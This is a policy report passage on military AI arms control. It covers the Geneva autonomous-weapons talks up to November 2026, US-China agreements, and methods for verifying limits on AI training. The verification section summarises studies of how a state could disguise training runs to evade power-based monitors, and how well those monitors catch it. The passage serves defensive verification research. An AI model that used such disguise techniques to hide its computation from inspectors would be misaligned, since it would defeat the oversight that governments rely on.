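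A lag in months may be a poor warning of such a lead. Suppose China is behind by the amount of research it could do in seven months at today's speed. AI then makes American research three times as fast and Chinese research two and a half times as fast. After a year, the United States has done 36 months' worth of research at today's speed and China 30, so the gap has grown from 7 months' worth to 13. But at its new speed, China needs only 5.2 months to reach the United States' current position, so its lag in calendar time has fallen even though the research gap has nearly doubled.

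Differences in ability, such as those CAISI estimates, would therefore be a better warning than the length of the lead in months. A growing difference would matter first in cyber operations, where a country can use a better model almost immediately. It would matter for ships and submarines only if the lead lasted long enough to build them.

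## The case for agreed limits and the record of negotiations

Two countries that compete over chips and models can still both lose from a war with each other. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based the classic case for arms control on this kind of shared risk in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it happens, or cheaper to prepare for. The enemies don't have to trust each other or disarm. They don't need a treaty either, because each can hold back as long as the other does.

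As Fujimoto and Benz explain, the argument works because war is not a zero-sum game, in which one side wins whatever the other loses. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance each year that an AI accident in one country looks like an attack to another, and that one such accident in four leads to war. The risk of war is then 1 percent a year, or about 18 percent over 20 years. If a reliable way to explain accidents meant that only one in ten led to war, the risk over 20 years would fall to about 8 percent for both countries, whichever had the better AI.

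### Limits that rivals might both want

Most countries give up very little by keeping humans in control of nuclear launch, since no leader wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. The main exception is a country that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they order a launch.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association considers the principle necessary but too vague. He points out in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that governments have not agreed on what human control means or how to hold each other to it. He proposes automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. He also wants governments to give leaders more time to think by abandoning plans for prompt retaliation.

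Incident notices are also easy to provide, although a government that reports an accident reveals something about its AI. Rules of conduct could forbid actions that endanger both sides, such as sending autonomous weapons near an enemy's nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz think the time may not be right for full arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from military AI. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of cuts in weapons.

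A ban on certain autonomous weapons would require more of states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control. Armies have their own reasons to avoid such weapons, which may hit the troops who launched them. In a working paper for the 2026 talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. This second ban would be harder to accept. A drone that keeps attacking soldiers after the enemy has jammed its radio link is very useful in a war like Ukraine's, and an army that is losing has little reason to give it up.

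Countries would risk the most by agreeing to limit frontier AI, because a rival that secretly kept developing it might get ahead in many fields at once. Both rivals would want such a limit only if each feared losing control of superintelligence more than it valued being the first to build it.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

Most talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. At a review conference in 2021, a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed only to ten days of further discussion in 2022.

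In 2023, the parties asked a group of government experts to write the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The agreed elements include a definition, a statement that the laws of war apply, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and keep people accountable for its use.

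The group took years to agree on the definition. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the group adopted the final version that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers intended it for. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore count even if the manufacturer sold it for remote-controlled scouting.

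The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have chosen and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. On his reading, the definition might not cover a missile sent against one convoy that an officer had identified, but it would cover a missile that searched a valley for any tank.

Agreement on what to discuss was progress, but it required concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliable and predictable weapons and to traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon was used. It also thought the language on prohibitions had been weakened.

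France and the United States wanted more work on weapons that change after approval. For example, an army might check a drone's software and then install an update that changes how the drone behaves. France also wanted to discuss how far a weapon may alter the limits of its own mission.

Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal duties. It holds that even paragraphs with the word "must" only repeat a state's existing obligations, and that human control does not have to be constant. If other governments read the elements this way, they can endorse them without changing what their armed forces do.

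### Why 163 votes did not produce a treaty

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. If each were 99 percent likely to accept a text, and they all decided independently, the chance that every one would accept it would be 28 percent. Consensus encourages major military powers to take part, because nobody can outvote them, but it also allows them to block rules they dislike.

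No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations. In 2023, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to collect views on autonomous weapons, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, the full Assembly called on the CCW parties to complete the elements with a view to future negotiation.

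On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Five opposed it and nine abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Support had hardly changed in three years, even though the request had become much stronger. But the United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, joined Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea in voting against. China abstained both times.

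Fewer governments were ready to negotiate. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 willing to do so on the basis of the experts' draft. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, barely more than half its members.

Russia argues that existing law is enough. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian benefits, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

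The United States welcomed the experts' definition and their work on human judgement. It asked for several more years of talks, with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In October, according to Excélsior, it proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding instrument. It took a similar position in 2021, when it suggested a code of conduct. Israel also opposes binding rules.

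China's position is less clear. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed it as supporting a ban on use only, which would leave it free to develop the weapons. China now says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls calculated ambiguity. As long as the United States and Russia are blocking a treaty, China can support one without accepting any limits.

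Supporters of a treaty want to act before armies come to depend on these weapons. In a joint statement with two other groups, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned of indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and killings for which nobody is held accountable. It called for a one-year mandate to ban some systems and regulate the rest.

### The November conference

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was trying to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine at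 the conference.

The delegates finished after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Some had rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to work on an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both have a point, since the experts have moved from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one, but the states that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

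Treaty supporters could negotiate their own agreement outside the CCW, as other governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. Singapore argued in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of making autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against moving them outside the CCW. A treaty without the major powers could still discourage some companies and smaller armies from adopting the weapons. But its members might leave if they faced a serious threat, as five countries bordering Russia recently did with the landmine treaty.

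### Declarations and summits on military AI

Other talks cover military AI more broadly, including software that recommends targets. In February 2023, the United States published a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to review the legality of new systems, test them throughout their lives, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control in decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before other states endorsed the declaration in November 2023.

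The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, in February 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit produced a text that governments could endorse without accepting legal duties.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
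| US political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No | No |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |

About 85 states attended the summit in A Coruña, so most of them did not sign. The text in The Hague was a general call to use AI responsibly, while the later texts had more detailed principles, which may explain some of the lost support. But the added detail can't explain why the United States stopped supporting principles close to those in its own declaration.

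One possible reason is a growing belief that speed matters more than shared rules. Elise Annett of the US National Defense University argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) that acting quickly with AI brings a greater advantage than slowly developing norms. She still wants legal and ethical limits, but built into command software from the start. That could make American systems safer, but it would not show China what the limits were.

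UN votes show the same American shift. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

On the same day, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea). Yet the American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution covers the whole command network and refers to the eventual elimination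 of nuclear weapons, so these three governments may have objected to its scope more than to the principle of human control.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. The statement was short and included no way to verify that either country complied, but it came from the two leading AI powers and concerned the limit that should require them to give up the least.

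In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had not explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments must first require their AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold could lead to too many minor reports, while a high one could delay a warning until the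 damage was obvious.

Secrecy is another difficulty. An American company might learn that its agent had entered a Chinese network through a flaw that US intelligence was also using. Washington would then have to choose between explaining the incident fully and protecting that access. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if both governments protected sensitive information.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed during their latest meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, so the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account. The agreement appears much broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions. But "taking part" could mean approving every strike or only setting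 a drone's search area an hour before it attacks. The United States was opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva at about the same time, which suggests that it understood the promise loosely.

None of these agreements limits how powerful frontier AI may become. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he said people had to be careful with it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The two governments have so far agreed only to talk about the risks of frontier AI.

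### Limits that governments and companies set themselves

A government can restrict its own forces without waiting for a rival to do the same. It may want to protect its troops from unreliable weapons, obey its own laws or reassure other countries. The best-known example is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

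The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before soldiers receive them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without other countries' agreement, so a rival has little reason to base its own plans on it.

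Companies set limits through the terms on which they sell AI. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over their contract. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Anthropic's Claude model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

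On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces used Claude in it.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case.

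OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes and restricted autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That policy includes Directive 3000.09, which permits some autonomous weapons, and the government could loosen the contract's restriction by changing its own rules.

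A company can refuse work it considers dangerous, but its refusal has little effect if another supplier accepts. Even if all American suppliers refused, China would not have to do the same. Company terms may prevent some misuse, particularly while only a few companies make the best models, but they are a poor basis for mutual restraint because Chinese officials cannot know whether a private contract will still be in force next year.

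### Would rivals cheat or use talks to catch up?

Dodge and Hochberg think it is a mistake to expect agreement on weapons while political goals conflict. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that adversaries cannot agree on meaningful limits because the hostility that makes them want arms control also prevents it. They add that a country that obeys a ban stops learning about the banned weapon, while one that cheats keeps learning. An American ban on autonomous weapons research could therefore leave US forces less able to defend against Chinese drones.

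They are also suspicious of China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. They think Beijing wants to use it to write the rules and gain access to American technology. Instead of negotiating, they would extend the controls on chips and chipmaking machines to software and rented computing power.

Schelling and Halperin expected arms control to take place between enemies, and their argument does not require political goals to converge. Two governments can disagree completely about Taiwan and still want to avoid a war caused by a faulty warning system. Denying chips to China would not reduce that danger, but it does not have to replace diplomacy either. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while signing arms treaties with it.

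The risk that a country will use talks to catch up also depends on which limit is being negotiated. A pause in frontier AI could help the country that is behind if it secretly continued its research, but an agreement to keep nuclear launch under human control would not bring China any closer to the best American models. In Geneva, the more visible problem has been delay by states that already have advanced weapons and can keep building them while the experts meet.

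Cheating also matters more for some agreements than for others. Suppose a country gains 10 from a limit if its rival complies, and loses 40 if the rival cheats without being caught in time. The country gains on average only if the chance of such cheating is below 20 percent. With an incident channel, the country might also gain 10 when it works but lose only 2 when the rival lies, because it has given up so little. The channel would then be worth having even if the rival lied 80 percent of the time.

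## Whether limits on military AI could be verified

A country that accepts a limit on military AI will want to know whether its rivals are complying, and some limits are much easier to check than others. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, and both are hard to hide. A requirement that drones wait for a human to approve their attacks is harder to check, because compliance depends on software that the owner can change after an inspection.

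### Checking a weapon

The instrument on autonomous weapons that experts are now writing in Geneva would be harder to verify. The same camera and chip can keep a drone on a target that a pilot chose or let it choose its own, and inspectors could not tell which by looking at it. Testing a random sample of one in a thousand of the four million drones that Scharre says Ukraine makes each year would mean 4,000 tests, and each result would hold only until the next software update. The tests would also show outsiders how the army's drones find targets and cope with jamming.

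Drones could keep a protected record of who approved each attack and when, for investigators to read after a suspected violation. This would expose violations only after people had died. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its record unless it has already transmitted a copy, which it cannot do while the enemy is jamming its signal.

According to the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), detailed rules on AI in weapons face severe political obstacles, but countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is no easier to check than a rule on drones, because the evidence is in networks that no nuclear power would open to a rival. Countries can still make that promise, since most have their own reasons to keep it.

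### The dead zone and the AI cartel

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a technology's resistance to arms control depends on whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Warships look different from cargo ships, so a rival can count them without learning much else. Nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but it occupies only a few sites, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the rest of the country's economy or armed forces.

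AI is widespread, and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control. To find out what a model is for, an inspector might need its code, its training data and details of how people use it. Giving inspectors that access could compromise a state's security, a conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman modelled. AI could also put other weapons in the dead zone by making them harder to distinguish from civilian technology. For example, a navy could put missiles on a crewless cargo ship, which would have no crew quarters to distinguish it from a civilian crewless ship.

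Governments can make military technology easier to recognise, sometimes without meaning to. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while space agencies still launched liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground.

Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form a "cartel" for military AI. Its members would agree to put a cryptographic watermark in military AI, run it on separate hardware and keep its decisions open to audit. They would sell advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

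The watermark is a weak safeguard against deliberate cheating, because a system without one may still be military. American forces already run Claude, a commercial model, inside their targeting software, and a cartel would have to persuade armies to give up the convenience of using such models. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their plan works only if secret cheating brings a small or short-lived advantage, and if the first state to reach AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. The cartel is therefore better suited to ordinary weapons than to a race for superintelligence.

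They think attempts to control AI itself will fail, largely because inspectors would have to see too much. That may be true of most limits, but for limits on large training runs, researchers have begun to test how much an inspector can learn from outside.

### How nuclear inspection developed

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes two tasks, checking the sites a country has declared and looking for sites it has not. To check declared sites, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) start with countries' reports of where their nuclear material is and how much they have. The inspectors measure the material, compare buildings with their plans and install surveillance equipment. To look for undeclared sites, the agency relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services, which have spies and satellites.

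Early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite them. Governments responded by giving inspectors more power to investigate suspicious places, under a model agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted in 1997, 40 years after it began work. The superpowers also moved slowly. Their 1972 agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence, and they did not accept regular inspections of missile sites until a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They extended these inspections to long-range missiles in 1991.

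Baker concludes that countries should start with a limited verification system for AI, be able to expand its powers quickly, and develop ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them. He thinks secrecy need not prevent verification, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. But with AI, countries may not have decades to improve a system by learning from its failures.

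Nuclear inspectors rely partly on the tiny particles that uranium enrichment leaves in dust, which they can find long afterwards. Inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish permitted from forbidden computation, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). They would need to measure the chips during the computation or obtain reliable records of it.

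### Finding and counting the chips

Proposed methods for verifying limits on AI range from locating chips to controlling what they can do. Most also reveal something the inspected country might prefer to hide.

| Method | What else the inspector learns | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where data centres are and how many chips they hold | Normal for nuclear sites; no treaty requires them for AI |
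| Satellites and electricity records | Little that spies could not find out already | Available now, but useful mainly for large sites |
| Chip counts | How much computing power the country has | Ordinary inspection methods, but no international register |
| Power sensors | What kind of work the chips do, and perhaps more | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
| Training records | Possibly the model and its data | Small demonstrations |
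| Hardware that enforces rules | Only what the rules require, if the design works | Proposed |

A declaration gives inspectors a claim to check, but they need other evidence to detect a violation. Satellite images can show large buildings with heavy cooling equipment, and electricity records can show how much power a building uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, draw about 10 megawatts continuously. An electricity company would notice this load, but other large users draw as much. At 1,000 chips the load is one megawatt, which is even less distinctive, and 100 chips would not be noticeable from outside the building.

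Inspectors can use satellite images and electricity records to look for hidden data centres. They can read the records only if the electricity company cooperates, and an owner can avoid them by generating power on site. The two methods work better together, because a data centre that looks like a warehouse may still use far more power than a warehouse would. Sensors that detect ground vibrations could help find underground sites.

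Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and check their serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds power accounting, which compares the electricity a site should need with what it uses. If the owner declares 10,000 H100s but the site draws 13 megawatts, the owner has to explain the difference. Counting fails if a country has a secret stockpile elsewhere, so inspectors would want to track chips from the factory. Chips sold before tracking began would be the hardest to find.

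### Telling training from other work

Some agreements would limit the training of new models but allow inference, which means running finished ones. Training makes a chip draw current in a distinctive pattern, because the chip regularly pauses its other work to update the model.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then disguised the training in four ways. The most effective disguise mixed inference with brief updates to a small part of the model, and the software detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the updates raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also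 slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that uses recordings of only the permitted work and flags anything unfamiliar as suspicious, so inspectors do not have to guess how a cheater might disguise training. The monitor found all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. But if the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the monitor may learn to accept training. In one test, training made up only 5 percent of the data that set the alarm threshold, yet the monitor completely missed one kind of disguised training and gave no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors.

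The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could deal with this by responding only when thousands of chips set off alarms together, which should happen during a large training run.

A single meter on a data centre's main power supply would be easier to install and protect than thousands of sensors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and found that it would detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute observations, but over a day the meter still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, this disguise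 nearly doubled the computing power needed to train an equally good model, and at worst multiplied it by 3.7. Nobody has yet repeated the result with measurements from a real data centre, and other machines that work in regular cycles could cause false alarms.

Power sensors may reveal more than their owners intend. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's design, its contents and what users typed. A slow meter outside the building would probably expose less than a fast sensor on every chip.

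These experiments weaken the dead-zone argument as it applies to limits on large training runs, because an inspector might be able to rule out such a run without seeing any code. They do not help verify rules about what a finished model does, because a power meter cannot show whether inference is serving a hospital, planning air strikes or running the automated researchers that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to prohibit.

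### Checking records without exposing secrets

A developer could save copies of its model throughout training, along with the data it used between them. Inspectors would pick some stretches of the training at random and repeat them on a trusted computer to see whether the results match. If the records of 5 percent of the stretches were false, checking 60 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. These checks can show that a record is genuine but not that it is complete, since a secret training run would have no record.

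Inspectors could copy random samples of the data going into and out of the chips to stop a developer from inventing records afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds this very difficult at the level of individual chips, where terabytes pass every second. Sampling between servers, where around 100 gigabytes pass every second, is more practical but shows inspectors less of the work. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that countries could quickly add to existing data centres.

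The records contain the developer's most valuable secrets, so the computer that checks them should report only whether they match. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests doing this in a special data centre that both sides have inspected. An article in Lawfare points out that both sides can read the checking program beforehand to make sure it stores nothing unnecessary, but they can't check what a human inspector remembers. The non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have demonstrated how two sides could inspect such code together, though both would still have to trust the machine that ran it.

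Cryptography is another way to prove that a computation followed the rules without showing its data, but the proofs require a lot of extra computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured this overhead for inference, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, all far short of a frontier training run. Proving which version of a model is running is more practical now, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting. This could show that a company was using the model that evaluators had tested.

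People can also check things that instruments miss. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they could see whether a company followed its own safety rules (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Rival governments would find this much harder to accept, because an evaluator with that much access could also be a spy.

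### Hardware that enforces the rules

Some of the checking could be built into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a small extra processor beside each AI chip that records what the chip does. Software would combine these records into a general statement, for example that no chip had taken part in a training run above an agreed size. The processor could also block forbidden work. One unsolved problem is that a cheater could do some of the computing elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data.

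*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rivals could trust such a processor. China would suspect a hidden weakness in an American design, and the United States would suspect one in a Chinese design. Each side could therefore supply its own processor, and the chip would stop working if the two processors disagreed. The processors would sit inside several protective cases made by different countries.

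Inspectors would also watch the factories and take some finished chips apart. If they tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. If only 100 chips had been altered, the chance would fall below 10 percent. Testing at this rate might deter a country that needed thousands of altered chips for a secret training run. It would do little to stop theft, because a single altered chip might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

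No country has built this system, and designing and installing it could take years. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a blunter hardware limit, which two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that are practical only for inference. This could slow the development of new models, but armies could still use existing models as they liked, and the world already has many chips that can train new ones.

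A treaty that came before the verification technology would have to be stricter. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off AI chips whenever inspectors could not adequately check their use. An idle data centre is relatively easy to verify because it draws little power. David (in Somerville), who describes himself as a non-expert, sensibly argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that better tools would mainly allow data centres to do useful work again under such a treaty.

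### Guarantees for a balance of power

Aarne and Petrie also consider using hardware guarantees to preserve a balance of power. For example, the United States and China could agree that their chips would not run any training above a certain size without approval from both. The country that was behind would then have less reason to fear a sudden leap by its rival, and so less reason to launch a preventive attack. Unlike a leader's promise of restraint, the limit would stay in place after a change of government. The two countries would also not need to keep their data centres vulnerable to sabotage, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires.

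A ceiling on the computing used to train AI helps ease fears of a general breakthrough, but it offers little protection against a specialised system built with existing models. A rival might threaten a country's nuclear deterrent by using AI to search sonar recordings and satellite images for its submarines, which need not involve a record-breaking training run. Hardware can measure how much computing takes place more easily than it can recognise what the computing is for. The two countries could allow only approved models to run, but then each navy would have to show the other its software for finding submarines.

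The approval mechanism could upset the balance if one country could use it to disable the other's chips in a crisis. Aarne and Petrie therefore advise against letting one bloc design the only processor that governs another bloc's chips. The guarantee also lasts only while countries use the approved chips, so a state could escape it by secretly making enough chips without the extra processor.

### Finding a secret project in time

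Suppose inspectors and intelligence services have a 10 percent chance of discovering a secret AI project in any given month. They would then have a 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53 percent, chance of missing a six-month breakout and about a 47 percent chance of detecting it. Adding a second, equally effective and independent method raises the monthly chance of detection to 19 percent and the six-month chance to 72 percent.

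The other side also needs time to respond. If it takes two months to restart its own programme, it has to discover the cheating within the first four months. The chance of that is 34 percent with one detection method and 57 percent with two. In Gan's model, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time makes cheating not worthwhile, but a government that fears permanent domination would want a much higher chance.

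Combining two detection methods helps less if the same trick defeats both. An underground data centre with its own power station could evade both satellites and checks of electricity records, and the chance of detection within six months would then stay close to 47 percent. Inspectors who follow chips from the factory, or employees willing to report a violation, would be more valuable than a second satellite.

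Better training methods will also make secret projects smaller. If the number of chips needed to train a given model fell to one thirty-second of today's in five years, as in the earlier example of a chip treaty, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would draw about 0.3 megawatts instead of 10. A site that small would be very hard to identify from outside, so inspectors would have to depend much more on knowing where every chip went.
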